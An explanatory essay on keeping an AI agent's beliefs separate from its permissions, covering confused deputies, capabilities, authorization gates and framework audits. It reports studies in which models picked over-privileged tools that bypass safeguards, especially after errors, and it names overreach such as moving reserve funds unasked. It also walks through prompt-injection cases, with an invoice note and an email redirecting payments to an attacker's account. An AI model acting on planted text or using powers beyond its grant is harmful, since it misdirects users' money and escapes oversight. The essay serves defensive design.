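# Separating what an AI agent believes from what it is allowed to do

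## Belief, permission and seven ways an agent can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, moving money, deleting files or publishing pages. It forms beliefs from what it reads, its own reasoning and the output of other agents. It also has permissions that somebody gave it. Computer scientists have designed many ways to keep beliefs separate from permissions, so that evidence, confidence or agreement does not give the agent permission to act. The underlying ideas date from the 1970s, and the designs differ a good deal in what they prevent.

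An electricity bill can illustrate the difference between what an agent believes and what it is allowed to do. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for tracing where the values in an agent's actions come from, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The agent proposes a transfer using the amount, 156.90 euros, and the account number in the file, and the right verdict is to allow it. If the user had asked only for a summary of the file, the agent might still read the invoice, compare it with earlier ones, correctly conclude that it is genuine, and propose the same transfer. The evidence would be as good as before, but the payment would be unauthorized because nobody asked for it.

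"The invoice is genuine" and "this agent may pay it" are different claims with different sources. The contract, the meter and the supplier's records settle the first. Only the account holder can settle the second, or someone to whom the account holder has handed the decision. Piling up evidence for the first claim does nothing for the second. It works the other way round too: a user can order the payment of an invoice that turns out to be forged, and then the agent has permission and is wrong about the world. (Belief here means only what a model's output treats as true. Nothing depends on whether models have beliefs in some richer sense.)

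### From text to payment

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot by itself transfer a cent. A loop around the model turns it into an agent. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the loop with a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The model reads the request and emits a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a function and its arguments, here a search of a recipe database. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and hands back the result as more text. The model reads that, asks the user to choose a recipe, checks the pantry, and finally places an order for whatever is missing. Siu and colleagues write each step as

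a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

At step t, the agent samples an action a from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory M. Sampling means that the same inputs can produce different proposed actions on different runs. All of these inputs reach the model as text, whether they came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

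That mixture makes prompt injection possible. Someone plants text in what an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to realistic agent applications, tests the attack on a banking assistant. The attacker submits an invoice with a note meant to redirect the payment from the real vendor to someone else. When the user later asks for help paying a bill, the assistant retrieves the invoice, including the note. In one run the assistant selected a payee and a payment method, then asked the user for confirmation before going further, because its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) required that. Asking for confirmation is useful, but it depends on the model continuing to follow the system prompt while under attack.

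An instruction inside a document is not always an attack. Siu and colleagues point out that "delete file with ID 13" can be a legitimate clean-up or the destruction of data, depending on who issued it and what the user wanted. A filter that checks only the words treats both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. Processors and databases have long enforced the separation of instructions from data, but language models receive both in a single stream, and persistent attackers have kept defeating attempts to mark which is which. A component outside the model, called a gate, should therefore allow or refuse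 each proposed action before it takes effect. An authorized user, administrator or developer sets the gate's policy, and nothing the agent reads can extend it.

### Who is speaking, and who is trusted

The vocabulary for gates comes largely from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard handles both authentication, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization, which means granting that person or program access to something specific.

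Their airline example shows the difference between belief and permission. A reservation agent is allowed to book and cancel seats, but the airline might not want that agent to be able to print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. Even if the agent is certain that the police officer is real and the request is reasonable, the decision still belongs to management.

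Language models do not reliably separate what they believe from what they are allowed to do. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models claims that were true in one version of a task and false in another, with no visible difference between the versions. When a claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often in the false version, and by a similar margin in the true one. The credentials made the model more likely to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. But in a separate experiment with verified identity alone, two models did not change at all and a third became more cautious.

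Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

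Agents strain both. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent chooses its own route to a goal. An agent with a report to write might process the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the agent requests for it, even though the task needs none of them. A single action can also set off effects in several other services, which the original permission check cannot detect.

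A small piece of logic makes the distinction between belief and permission exact. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, write "A says s" when a principal A makes a statement s. A principal can be a person, a machine or a communication channel, and s can be a fact or a command. From "A says s" alone, s does not follow. It follows only with a further premise, "A controls s", which abbreviates

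(A says s) ⊃ s

where ⊃ means "if … then". An access control list, the list a server consults before it grants a request, is then simply a list of such premises.

For the electricity invoice, let g stand for "the invoice is genuine" and pay for "transfer 156.90 euros to the supplier".

| Statement | Premise about trust | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier says g | Supplier controls g | g |
| Supplier says pay | none | nothing |
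| User says pay | User controls pay | pay |

An invoice normally falls in the middle row, since every invoice is a request for money. Trust depends on both the principal and the statement, so a supplier can be trusted completely on g and not at all on pay.

Pay cannot be derived from g unless somebody adds a rule connecting them. A company might adopt the rule g ⊃ pay, under which the agent pays every genuine invoice. Then "Supplier says g" yields g, and g yields pay. That may be a sensible rule for small utility bills, and if someone entitled to make it adopted it, it is a valid grant, meaning a decision that the agent may cause certain effects. But whoever controls g now controls pay as well. Evidence ordinarily becomes permission in this way, by valid inference from a rule that was deliberately adopted.

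The calculus also has a notation for quotation. "B quoting A says s" means that B says that A says s. An agent that faithfully reported what it read would produce "Agent says Supplier says pay", and a bank that believed the report would conclude only "Supplier says pay". A tool call usually carries no such quotation, so prompt injection can be described as removing the quotation from someone else's words. If a planted note persuades the model to emit a transfer to account X, the bank receives "Agent says pay X" and sends the money if the agent is on its list for payments.

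Documents can still legitimately influence payments. When the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the amount and account number both come from that invoice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice within a grant from expanding the grant. In their example, an agent may send a report to a partner's contact person. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which resolves an open choice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob in as well, that would be a new disclosure, which the document cannot authorize, however relevant its contents are.

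### A strict version and a ceiling version

"Keeping belief out of permission" can mean two things. In the strict version, the gate gives the same answer to a proposed action whatever the agent believes. The answer depends only on the action, the policy and the state of the system, not on the agent's reasons or confidence. This is a form of what security researchers call noninterference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that "high" inputs must not affect "low" outputs. A violation is a pair of runs with the same low inputs and different low outputs. Here, the agent's beliefs are the high inputs and the gate's answer is the low output. A tester can run the agent once convinced that an invoice is genuine and once convinced that it is forged, have it propose the identical transfer both times, and compare the gate's answers.

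Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, builds something close to this. The gate sits between the agent's reasoning and the tools. It converts each proposed call into a standard form, then decides whether to approve it based on the call, the policy and a snapshot of the system's state. A tool runs only if it receives a signed approval for that exact call. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool without going through the gate failed. Fatmi explicitly excludes the question of whether the agent's intention was correct.

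The experiments by Zhu and colleagues show the gap between what models request and what such a gate lets through. One of their examples is a 100-dollar expense claim that the authoritative record does not approve. When the proof of authorization was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The gate executed none of these requests because it rejects every invalid proof by design, so the request rates are the more informative result. In a further test, with Llama alone, a false claim could pass the gate if it came with a valid proof from a compromised signer.

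So the strict version insulates the gate's answer and nothing else. The agent's beliefs still determine which of the permitted actions it proposes.

The ceiling version lets beliefs count, in one direction. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, have the user fix a ceiling B when making the grant: the largest set of effects the grant can ever permit. The active permission, the part of B that the agent may use at the moment, can shrink and recover as evidence comes in, but the gate always intersects it with B. Writing P(E) for the active permission given a body of evidence E, the requirement is

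P(E) ⊆ B for every E

Suppose B covers payments of up to 500 euros to listed suppliers. An odd-looking invoice can reduce the active permission to nothing until a person has looked at it, but even a thousand flawless payments cannot raise the limit to 501 euros. Because the limit holds for every E, it applies to forged and excellent evidence alike, and nobody has to tell them apart. The proof needs several assumptions about the gate and belongs with the discussion of agents that earn permission through a good record.

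Zhang and Zhang separate competence (what an agent can infer or plan), affordance (what its software lets it attempt) and authority (what the surrounding system will permit). An increase in competence does not justify raising B. In *AIRGuard*, a guard that checks agents' actions at runtime, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply the same one-way rule to risk estimates. An estimate can make the guard stricter but can never legitimize an action outside the grant. They summarize the rule as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that authority only narrow as an agent accumulates memory, and finds that only 72 of the 435 items it covers deal with authority.

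*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, argues by contrast that permissions fixed in advance are hazardous for such unpredictable systems. It defines an action as permitted if its risk, scored by confidentiality, irreversibility and reach, is below the current level of trust. That definition alone includes no ceiling B, so enough trust would permit any action. The objection to fixed permissions is fair, because nobody can list in advance every step an open-ended task will need. A ceiling only partly answers it, because someone still has to guess B, and a guess that permits too much gives little protection.

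The strict version is easier to audit, but even a well-founded alarm has no effect on its gate. The ceiling version can respond to such an alarm, which also means that anyone able to feed it alarming evidence can block legitimate payments.

### Who can write the facts

Both versions of the gate need information about the system, and even Fatmi's takes a snapshot of its state. To rule on the electricity payment, a gate needs the balance, the requester's identity, the list of approved accounts and a record of what the company has already paid. Each of those entries exists because some person or program took it to be true. The strict version therefore keeps out the agent's beliefs at the moment of action, but it cannot exclude beliefs that someone, possibly the agent itself, wrote into the database earlier.

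The practical question is therefore who can write the facts the gate relies on. Saltzer and Schroeder posed it in 1975 about a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of who has access, can change who may change that list, and so on. For an invoice, the chain of checks might include a tool that updates supplier records from incoming mail.

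*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) measures what happens when planted text can forge a fact that an agent's permissions depend on. The system it tests hides a dangerous tool from the agent until a particular fact is on record. For example, transfer_funds stays hidden until payment_confirmed is set. Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, may set such a fact, and tools that copy in outside text may not. The test used a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction it can, and an attack counted as successful if the agent called the targeted tool. With the rule intact, no attacks succeeded. When the planted text could forge the fact, the success rate rose to 25%, the same as for a comparison system with no authorization check. That match matters more than the figure itself, which reflects the benchmark's design, in which 20 of 80 tasks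 offered a dangerous shortcut.

Iyer and Babu's own list of trusted steps shows how easily belief and permission can be confused. In the benchmark, reading a file sets deletion_approved for it. They specify that such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, never from free text, which keeps an attacker's words out. But metadata picked up by a read operation is a fact about the file, while approval is supposed to be someone's decision.

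Facts can also be missing. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a gate that fills in the unknown facts in every possible way, works out the action the policy prescribes for each, and proceeds only if the action is always the same. If it is unclear which department ordered the electricity, but the policy prescribes payment in every case, the gate allows the payment. If it is unclear whether the company has already paid, the prescribed actions differ and the gate abstains. This handles missing facts properly but does not protect against wrong ones, since the guarantee holds only if every fact marked as known is correct.

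An agent can also go wrong by relying on a fact that is no longer true. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment based on a real approval, which someone then revokes. The paper's remedy is to require that the agent's permission and the facts behind it still hold when the action takes effect.

### Seven failures

For each of the nine cases that follow, from a 1970s compiler to the permission systems of 2026, we examine which of the seven failures below the design prevents, under what assumptions, and which it does not address. The examples all involve a company's payment agent.

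1. *Misapplied authority*: the agent uses its own permission for a request whose author lacks it. A trainee with no right to pay suppliers asks the agent to pay one, and it does. (Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.)
2. *Injected instruction*: untrusted content chooses the action or its arguments. A note in an invoice supplies a different account number, and the agent uses it.
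3. *Wrong belief*: the agent holds a valid permission and uses it on a false view of the facts. It misreads the ledger and pays an invoice that the company settled last week.
4. *Overreach*: the agent serves the user's goal by a step the user did not authorize. The current account is short, so it moves money out of the reserve fund to pay on time.
5. *Permission growth*: evidence, a good record or a policy update widens what the agent may do. After a hundred correct payments the software raises the agent's limit tenfold, and nobody entitled to decide that has decided it.
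6. *Shared error*: several approvers agree because they rely on the same faulty source. Three reviewing agents confirm a payee after looking it up in the same outdated supplier file.
7. *Harm within permission*: every step is permitted and the result is still harmful. Twenty payments of 490 euros each pass under a limit of 500 and leave nothing for wages.

A single incident can involve more than one of these failures, and injected instructions can be hard to distinguish from wrong beliefs. Suppose an agent reads a note reading "our bank details have changed" and pays the new account. The note contains no command, but it still counts as an injected instruction because untrusted content determined which account was paid. If the agent instead pays the wrong supplier because it confused two approved suppliers with similar names, and nobody planted anything, the failure is a wrong belief. A rule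 against taking account numbers from untrusted text would stop the first payment but not the second.

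## A compiler that overwrote the billing file: the confused deputy and capabilities

The standard example of misapplied authority comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. In about 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records because a user typed the name of the billing file into a command. The command ran a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had no bug in the usual sense, and the operating system enforced its rules correctly.

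### How the records were lost

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Users started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT, and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file whose name they had built into the program. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

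The billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A user found out the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The compiler had the licence, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system never checked this, because the compiler's licence was enough. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the operating system received "Compiler says write to BILL", when the accurate version would have been "Compiler quoting User says write to BILL".

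### Why checking the file name does not work

Hardy considers several ways to make the compiler more careful about file names and finds a problem with each. Refusing to write debugging output to another directory would block users who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Refusing to write anything in SYSX would block people with legitimate access who wanted output there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the output code. Refusing only the name (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one.

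Moving the billing records out of SYSX would not have been enough either, because the statistics file also needs protection. The compiler has to be able to write to (SYSX)STAT, so a user could name that file as the destination for debugging output and wipe out the statistics, even if the compiler had no other special permission. Least privilege therefore does not remove the flaw. In a mailing-list discussion that Mark Miller opened with *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), Alan Karp writes that least privilege has nothing to do with the problem. That's a little too strong, since a licence limited to the statistics file would have saved the billing records.

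Hardy points out that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler its licence. To notice, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been clear. Adjusting the operating system's rules was no easier. Each new clause that allowed programs to open more files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

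### Two permissions and no way to choose between them

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources. It had the user's permissions, because a program on this system could do whatever the person running it could do, and it also had those granted by the licence. The programmers intended the licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on other people's authority and could not keep the two sources separate.

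Karp (2026) defines the term in *Confused deputy*, another mailing-list thread: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else." Designating a resource means specifying which one an action should affect. At Tymshare, the user designated the file by typing its name, and the permission came from the licence.

The licence is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open when an approved person walks up. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program is running under.

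Tymshare addressed this by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two permissions before opening a file. Under the user's hat, the request for (SYSX)BILL would have failed, as it should. But the changes spread through the whole system. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and it was not obvious how to extend the idea to permissions for things other than files.

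### A reference that carries its own permission

Hardy favours a different approach using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it to write statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would need no file names for either purpose, and the operating system would have no list to consult.

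To repeat the incident under this arrangement, the user would have to pass the compiler a capability to write to the billing file, and the user doesn't have one. Typing "(SYSX)BILL" wouldn't help, because the compiler accepts only a capability, and typing a file's name doesn't create one. The statistics file is safe for the same reason, even though the compiler can write to it. The protection also holds no matter when somebody gives the compiler more permissions, because the code for debugging output uses only the capability that came with the request.

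The table compares the designs on three requests for debugging output.

| Request | Licence, as built | Refuse all of SYSX | Switch hats | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user chooses the billing file | File lost | Refused | Refused | User has no reference to pass |
| Ordinary user chooses the statistics file | File lost | Refused | Refused | User has no reference to pass |
| Person with access to SYSX chooses a file there | Written | Wrongly refused | Written | Written |

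Switching hats does as well as capabilities on all three, so the incident alone is not a reason to prefer either. Hardy argues for capabilities because one mechanism covers every source of permission and every kind of resource. He also reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy's opinion is informed but not neutral, since he was an architect at Key Logic, which built a capability system called KeyKOS.

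Two ordinary Unix commands show the same contrast. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares "cp foo.txt bar.txt" with "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", both of which copy one file to another. The first passes two names to the program cp, so cp must be able to open any file the user might name. In the second, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and hands cat two open connections, which are all it needs. But Unix still runs cat with the user's full permissions, so cat is not actually limited to those connections.

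The idea was already a decade old when Tymshare's billing file was overwritten. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 history of capability systems. In their design, each running process has a list of capabilities. Each capability identifies an object and the operations allowed on it, and the process uses a capability by giving its position in the list. A process can create a subordinate process, which starts with an empty list, and copy some of its own capabilities into that list. It can also narrow them as it copies. For example, a process that can read and write a segment of memory can give its subordinate permission only to read it. Passing on a permission in narrower form, and never in wider form, is called attenuation.

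Dennis and Van Horn also provided for services like Tymshare's compiler. In their design, a "protected procedure" runs with its creator's list of capabilities and receives one more from the caller. A compiler built this way would have had a capability for the statistics file on its own list and received one for the output file from the user. The first system based on the design ran on a modified PDP-1 minicomputer at MIT, and students used it until the mid-1970s. It kept the lists in a part of memory that programs could neither read nor change, so no program could invent a capability for itself.

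### The dispute with access control lists

Most operating systems nevertheless kept access control lists. Miller and colleagues set out to refute three common beliefs about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access control lists, that they cannot be confined, and that they cannot be revoked. People had cited the last two as reasons not to use capabilities.

The belief that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from a standard teaching aid, the access matrix. It has a row for each program or user and a column for each resource, and each cell records what that program or user may do with that resource. An access control list is a column of the matrix, stored with the resource. A list of capabilities is a row, stored with the program. All the columns together contain the same information as all the rows, so the choice between them seems to affect only how that information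 is stored.

Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix omits how a program refers to a resource and how the cells change over time. An access control list points from the resource to the program, so the program needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file name. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it can serve as both the name and the permission. In both designs, the compiler may write to the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, and the user may not, so the matrix entries are the same. But under access control lists, a user can get the compiler to overwrite the file by typing its name, whereas under capabilities the user would have to pass a capability for the file and doesn't have one.

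The two designs also differ in how finely they can divide permissions. An access control list has to name the parties it admits, so administrators tend to list user accounts, which change slowly. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own set of permissions. This matters for least privilege because two copies of the same program may be doing different jobs for the same user.

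Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two designs differ, using a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks a program's permission when it writes to a location. Under the capability rules, a program cannot even obtain a reference for writing to a location without permission to write there. Every program that runs to completion under the capability rules also does so under the access control rules, but the reverse is false. The capability rules stop a program that merely stores a reference it may not use, while the access control rules let it run. Both sets of rules prevent a program from writing where it has no permission. Access control does not defend against confused deputy attacks, while capabilities prevent at least some of them.

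Some people believe that capabilities cannot be confined, meaning that anyone who holds one can pass it to anyone else. W. E. Boebert made an influential version of this argument in 1984. In his example, Alice has a low security clearance and Bob a high one, and Bob must not be able to copy secrets down to Alice's level. Both can read a low-level area of memory, but only Alice can write to it. Alice stores her capability to write to that area in the area itself. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets there, where Alice can read them.

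The attack works only if a program can store capabilities wherever it can store data. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so Bob can be allowed to read data from the low-level area but not to take capabilities from it. A program can pass a capability to another only if it already has a reference to the recipient. Two unconnected groups of programs therefore cannot become connected, which Miller and Shapiro summarize as "only connectivity begets connectivity". This kind of confinement doesn't stop a program from passing on information. If Alice may read a file and send messages to Bob, she can send him the file's contents.

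Boebert's argument does hold for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits. This exception matters for AI agents because a language model can copy a string into any text it writes. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a permission system for language-model agents, issues capabilities as signed tokens. It binds each token to one agent and one session, so a copy is useless to an agent in an unrelated session.

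Whoever grants a capability can plan for revoking it, even though nobody can reach into a program and remove a capability it holds. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a resource called Carol. She creates a forwarder that passes messages on to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the switch that turns it off. When she turns it off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives access to Carol, either for him or for anyone he passed it to. David Redell described this method in 1974. Alice has to hand out the forwarder from the start, and turning it off cannot undo anything Bob has already done.

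Miller and colleagues trace the beliefs about confinement and revocation to the comparison of a capability to a key that its holder can copy and give away. Both beliefs are true of such keys, so the replies to them apply only to systems that control how capabilities are passed. A product may call its tokens capabilities without controlling how they are passed.

### What a deputy can still get wrong

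Karp started the 2026 thread by asking whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie answered that they are possible, because a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. If Tymshare's compiler had kept a table that mapped the text "BILL" to a capability for the billing file, the user could have destroyed the records just as before. Miller and colleagues had given a similar warning about a deputy that tries every capability it has until one works.

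Miller replied in the same thread that the protection is guaranteed only if the deputy designates every resource by a capability. He called this "a severe restriction" that many normal programs do not satisfy, although he expected most of them to be safe anyway.

Rajani and colleagues make the limit precise. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location that the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

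- the location ends up with the same contents whatever the attacker does; or
- the attacker could have written those contents there directly.

The attack on the billing file violates both, and the capability rules prevent it. They do not prevent attacks in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. For example, a web server may copy text from a form into a protected database, or an attacker may change a true-or-false setting that determines which of two values the deputy writes.

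Capabilities do prevent every such attack if the deputy never has a reference to a protected location of interest to the attacker. Rajani and colleagues call this condition "extremely strong", and Tymshare's compiler would not meet it because it needs a reference to the statistics file. Some influence is also legitimate, since users are supposed to affect the statistics by compiling programs. The definition therefore exempts steps that the programmer has marked as deliberately acting on someone else's input. To address the remaining attacks, Rajani and colleagues track where each value came from.

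### A language model with many capabilities

A language-model agent usually designates things by text. For each tool call, the software around the model looks up the tool's name in a table of tools the agent may use. This is very close to Leslie's deputy with a table, and arguably worse, because the client's choice reaches the model in the same stream as every document the agent has read. Even if each entry in the table is an unforgeable capability, a sentence planted in one of those documents can affect which entry the model picks.

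David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), he argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. He recommends safeguards outside the model and cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

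This works like Tymshare's hat-switching, except that software outside the model chooses the hat. The rule would stop an email from triggering a payment. It would also stop the agent from paying a real invoice that arrived by email, unless some other component took over with the user's permission.

A model can choose badly among its permissions even without an attacker. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had broader powers than necessary or bypassed safeguards. The first call to each of the other three, the ordinary tools, returned a temporary error. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of the tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2,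 for example, began with a powerful tool only 5 times, but turned to one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two.

In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools do this through the normal personnel process. The others write directly to the database, force the change through an administrator's console, or update every company directory with master credentials. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, adding a note to each tool's description stating the tool's level of privilege. The notes reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege notes mainly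 delayed the switch to powerful tools until the model had tried the ordinary ones. Combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, the notes raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case.

Both studies measured how often a model makes the right choice, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026, which may choose better. But Hardy's design left the compiler no choice to make. The equivalent for the personnel task would be to give the agent a single capability that can only change this employee's manager through the normal process. The agent then couldn't use the master credentials, however many errors it ran into.

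Someone still has to decide which capability to hand over, and that decision is harder with an agent than with a compiler. In the cat example, the user chose both files before the program started. A user who says "pay the electricity bill" expects the agent to find the account. The agent can either find it first and then ask for a capability to pay it, or start with a broader capability and choose the account itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao take the second approach. Their sample policy allows one transfer within 30 seconds but leaves the recipient as an argument. An attacker might supply that argument, so they add a separate check on where it came from.

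### The payment agent with a single capability

Suppose the company's payment agent works strictly as Hardy proposed and can pay only with capabilities that come with a request. The trainee who has no right to pay suppliers has no such capability to pass on, so the agent cannot make the payment. This prevents misapplied authority, provided that nobody can forge a capability and the agent has no other way to pay.

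Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to deal with the electricity bill, and gives it a capability to make one payment of up to 200 euros to the supplier's account. The agent cannot top up the current account from the reserve fund, because it has no reference to the fund. A note in an invoice cannot redirect the money to another account, but it can still lead the agent to pay a bill that the manager wanted to dispute. If the agent hands the job to another program, it can lower the limit to 100 euros but cannot raise it to 300. The mechanism does allow someone with broader permission to issue a larger capability after a run of good payments.

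The capability is also no evidence that the payment is a good idea. If the company settled the bill last week, the agent can still pay it again. If three reviewers took the account number from an outdated supplier file, the money will go to the wrong account. And if the manager issues twenty capabilities for 490 euros each, all twenty payments are valid, even if they leave nothing for wages.

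## A changed payout account: why a list of allowed tools is not authorization

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop around the model and carries out its tool calls. The framework gives each agent a tool menu, the list of tools it can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited three frameworks and found that none of them, by default, also checks the values that a model puts into a call.

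The "capability gates" of the title are lists of allowed tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. A list permits the agent to call a function but does not fix which account the function acts on. The model supplies the account as text, much as Tymshare's users typed in file names. The libraries lack per-call authorization, which would check each tool call, with its actual argument values, before it runs.

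### One call in three libraries

Suppose a payment company pays an online shop's revenue into the account acct_MERCHANT_001. The shop's agent reads email, and its allowed tools include update_payout_account because shops sometimes change banks. An email that looks like a routine finance notice gives a new account, acct_ATTACKER_999. The model believes the email and emits a call to update_payout_account with that value.

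In LangChain and its companion library, LangGraph, the dispatcher looks up the tool's name in a table and runs the tool with the input the model supplied. The lookup succeeds because the name is on the list of allowed tools. LangChain usually also checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which specifies the arguments a tool takes and their types. The schema requires text, and acct_MERCHANT_001 and acct_ATTACKER_999 are both text, so no type check can tell them apart. The tool therefore runs, and the shop's takings go to the attacker.

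A developer could add a check at this point using *wrap_tool_call*, a hook in LangChain's *ToolNode*, the component that runs the tools. The *ToolNode* reference lists the hook's default as "None", and the hook's own documentation suggests using it for retries, monitoring or modification.

LlamaIndex checks even less at this step. The code in LlamaIndex's *Agent Classes* tests whether the tool's name is in the agent's table and, if so, calls the tool with the model's arguments. If the name is missing, the model gets a message telling it to select an available tool. Some developers add a retriever, which picks tools from a larger collection to suit the request. When the model calls a tool, the code runs the retriever again, using the name the model supplied as the search text. The model can therefore call a tool it was not offered, if a search for that tool's name retrieves it.

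The third library, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It has a fixed list of permitted actions, and the developer can restrict the API key, the credential that the toolkit presents to Stripe. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies. If the key permits refunds, the agent can refund the wrong payment.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem by running LangChain's real dispatch code with a mock payout tool. The test replaced the model with a fixed output proposing the attacker's account, and the tool changed the account. A companion demonstration did the same with LlamaIndex. One run of each is enough to show that the default code allows such a call. The conclusion about Stripe's toolkit is based only on reading its public source code.

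### Who should do the checking

A framework cannot know which bank account belongs to the shop, so this may not be the framework's fault. The developer can write the check into update_payout_account, which makes the application safe from this attack whatever the framework does. Mellafe Zuvic accepts this and does not report the defaults as software vulnerabilities. The danger is that a developer will assume the list of allowed tools and the schema already perform this check.

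Both frameworks also let a developer require a person's approval. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* shows how to make a tool wait for a "yes" before it acts. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes an optional component that pauses the agent before it runs any tool the developer has listed. The developer can also test the arguments so that the agent pauses only when, for example, the payout account is not on an approved list. But any tool the developer forgot to list runs without a pause. LangChain also repeats the test when the agent resumes, and if the test no longer calls for a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer has just rejected the call. So if somebody added the attacker's account to the approved list while the reviewer was deciding, the tool would run despite the rejection.

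Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before the call runs.

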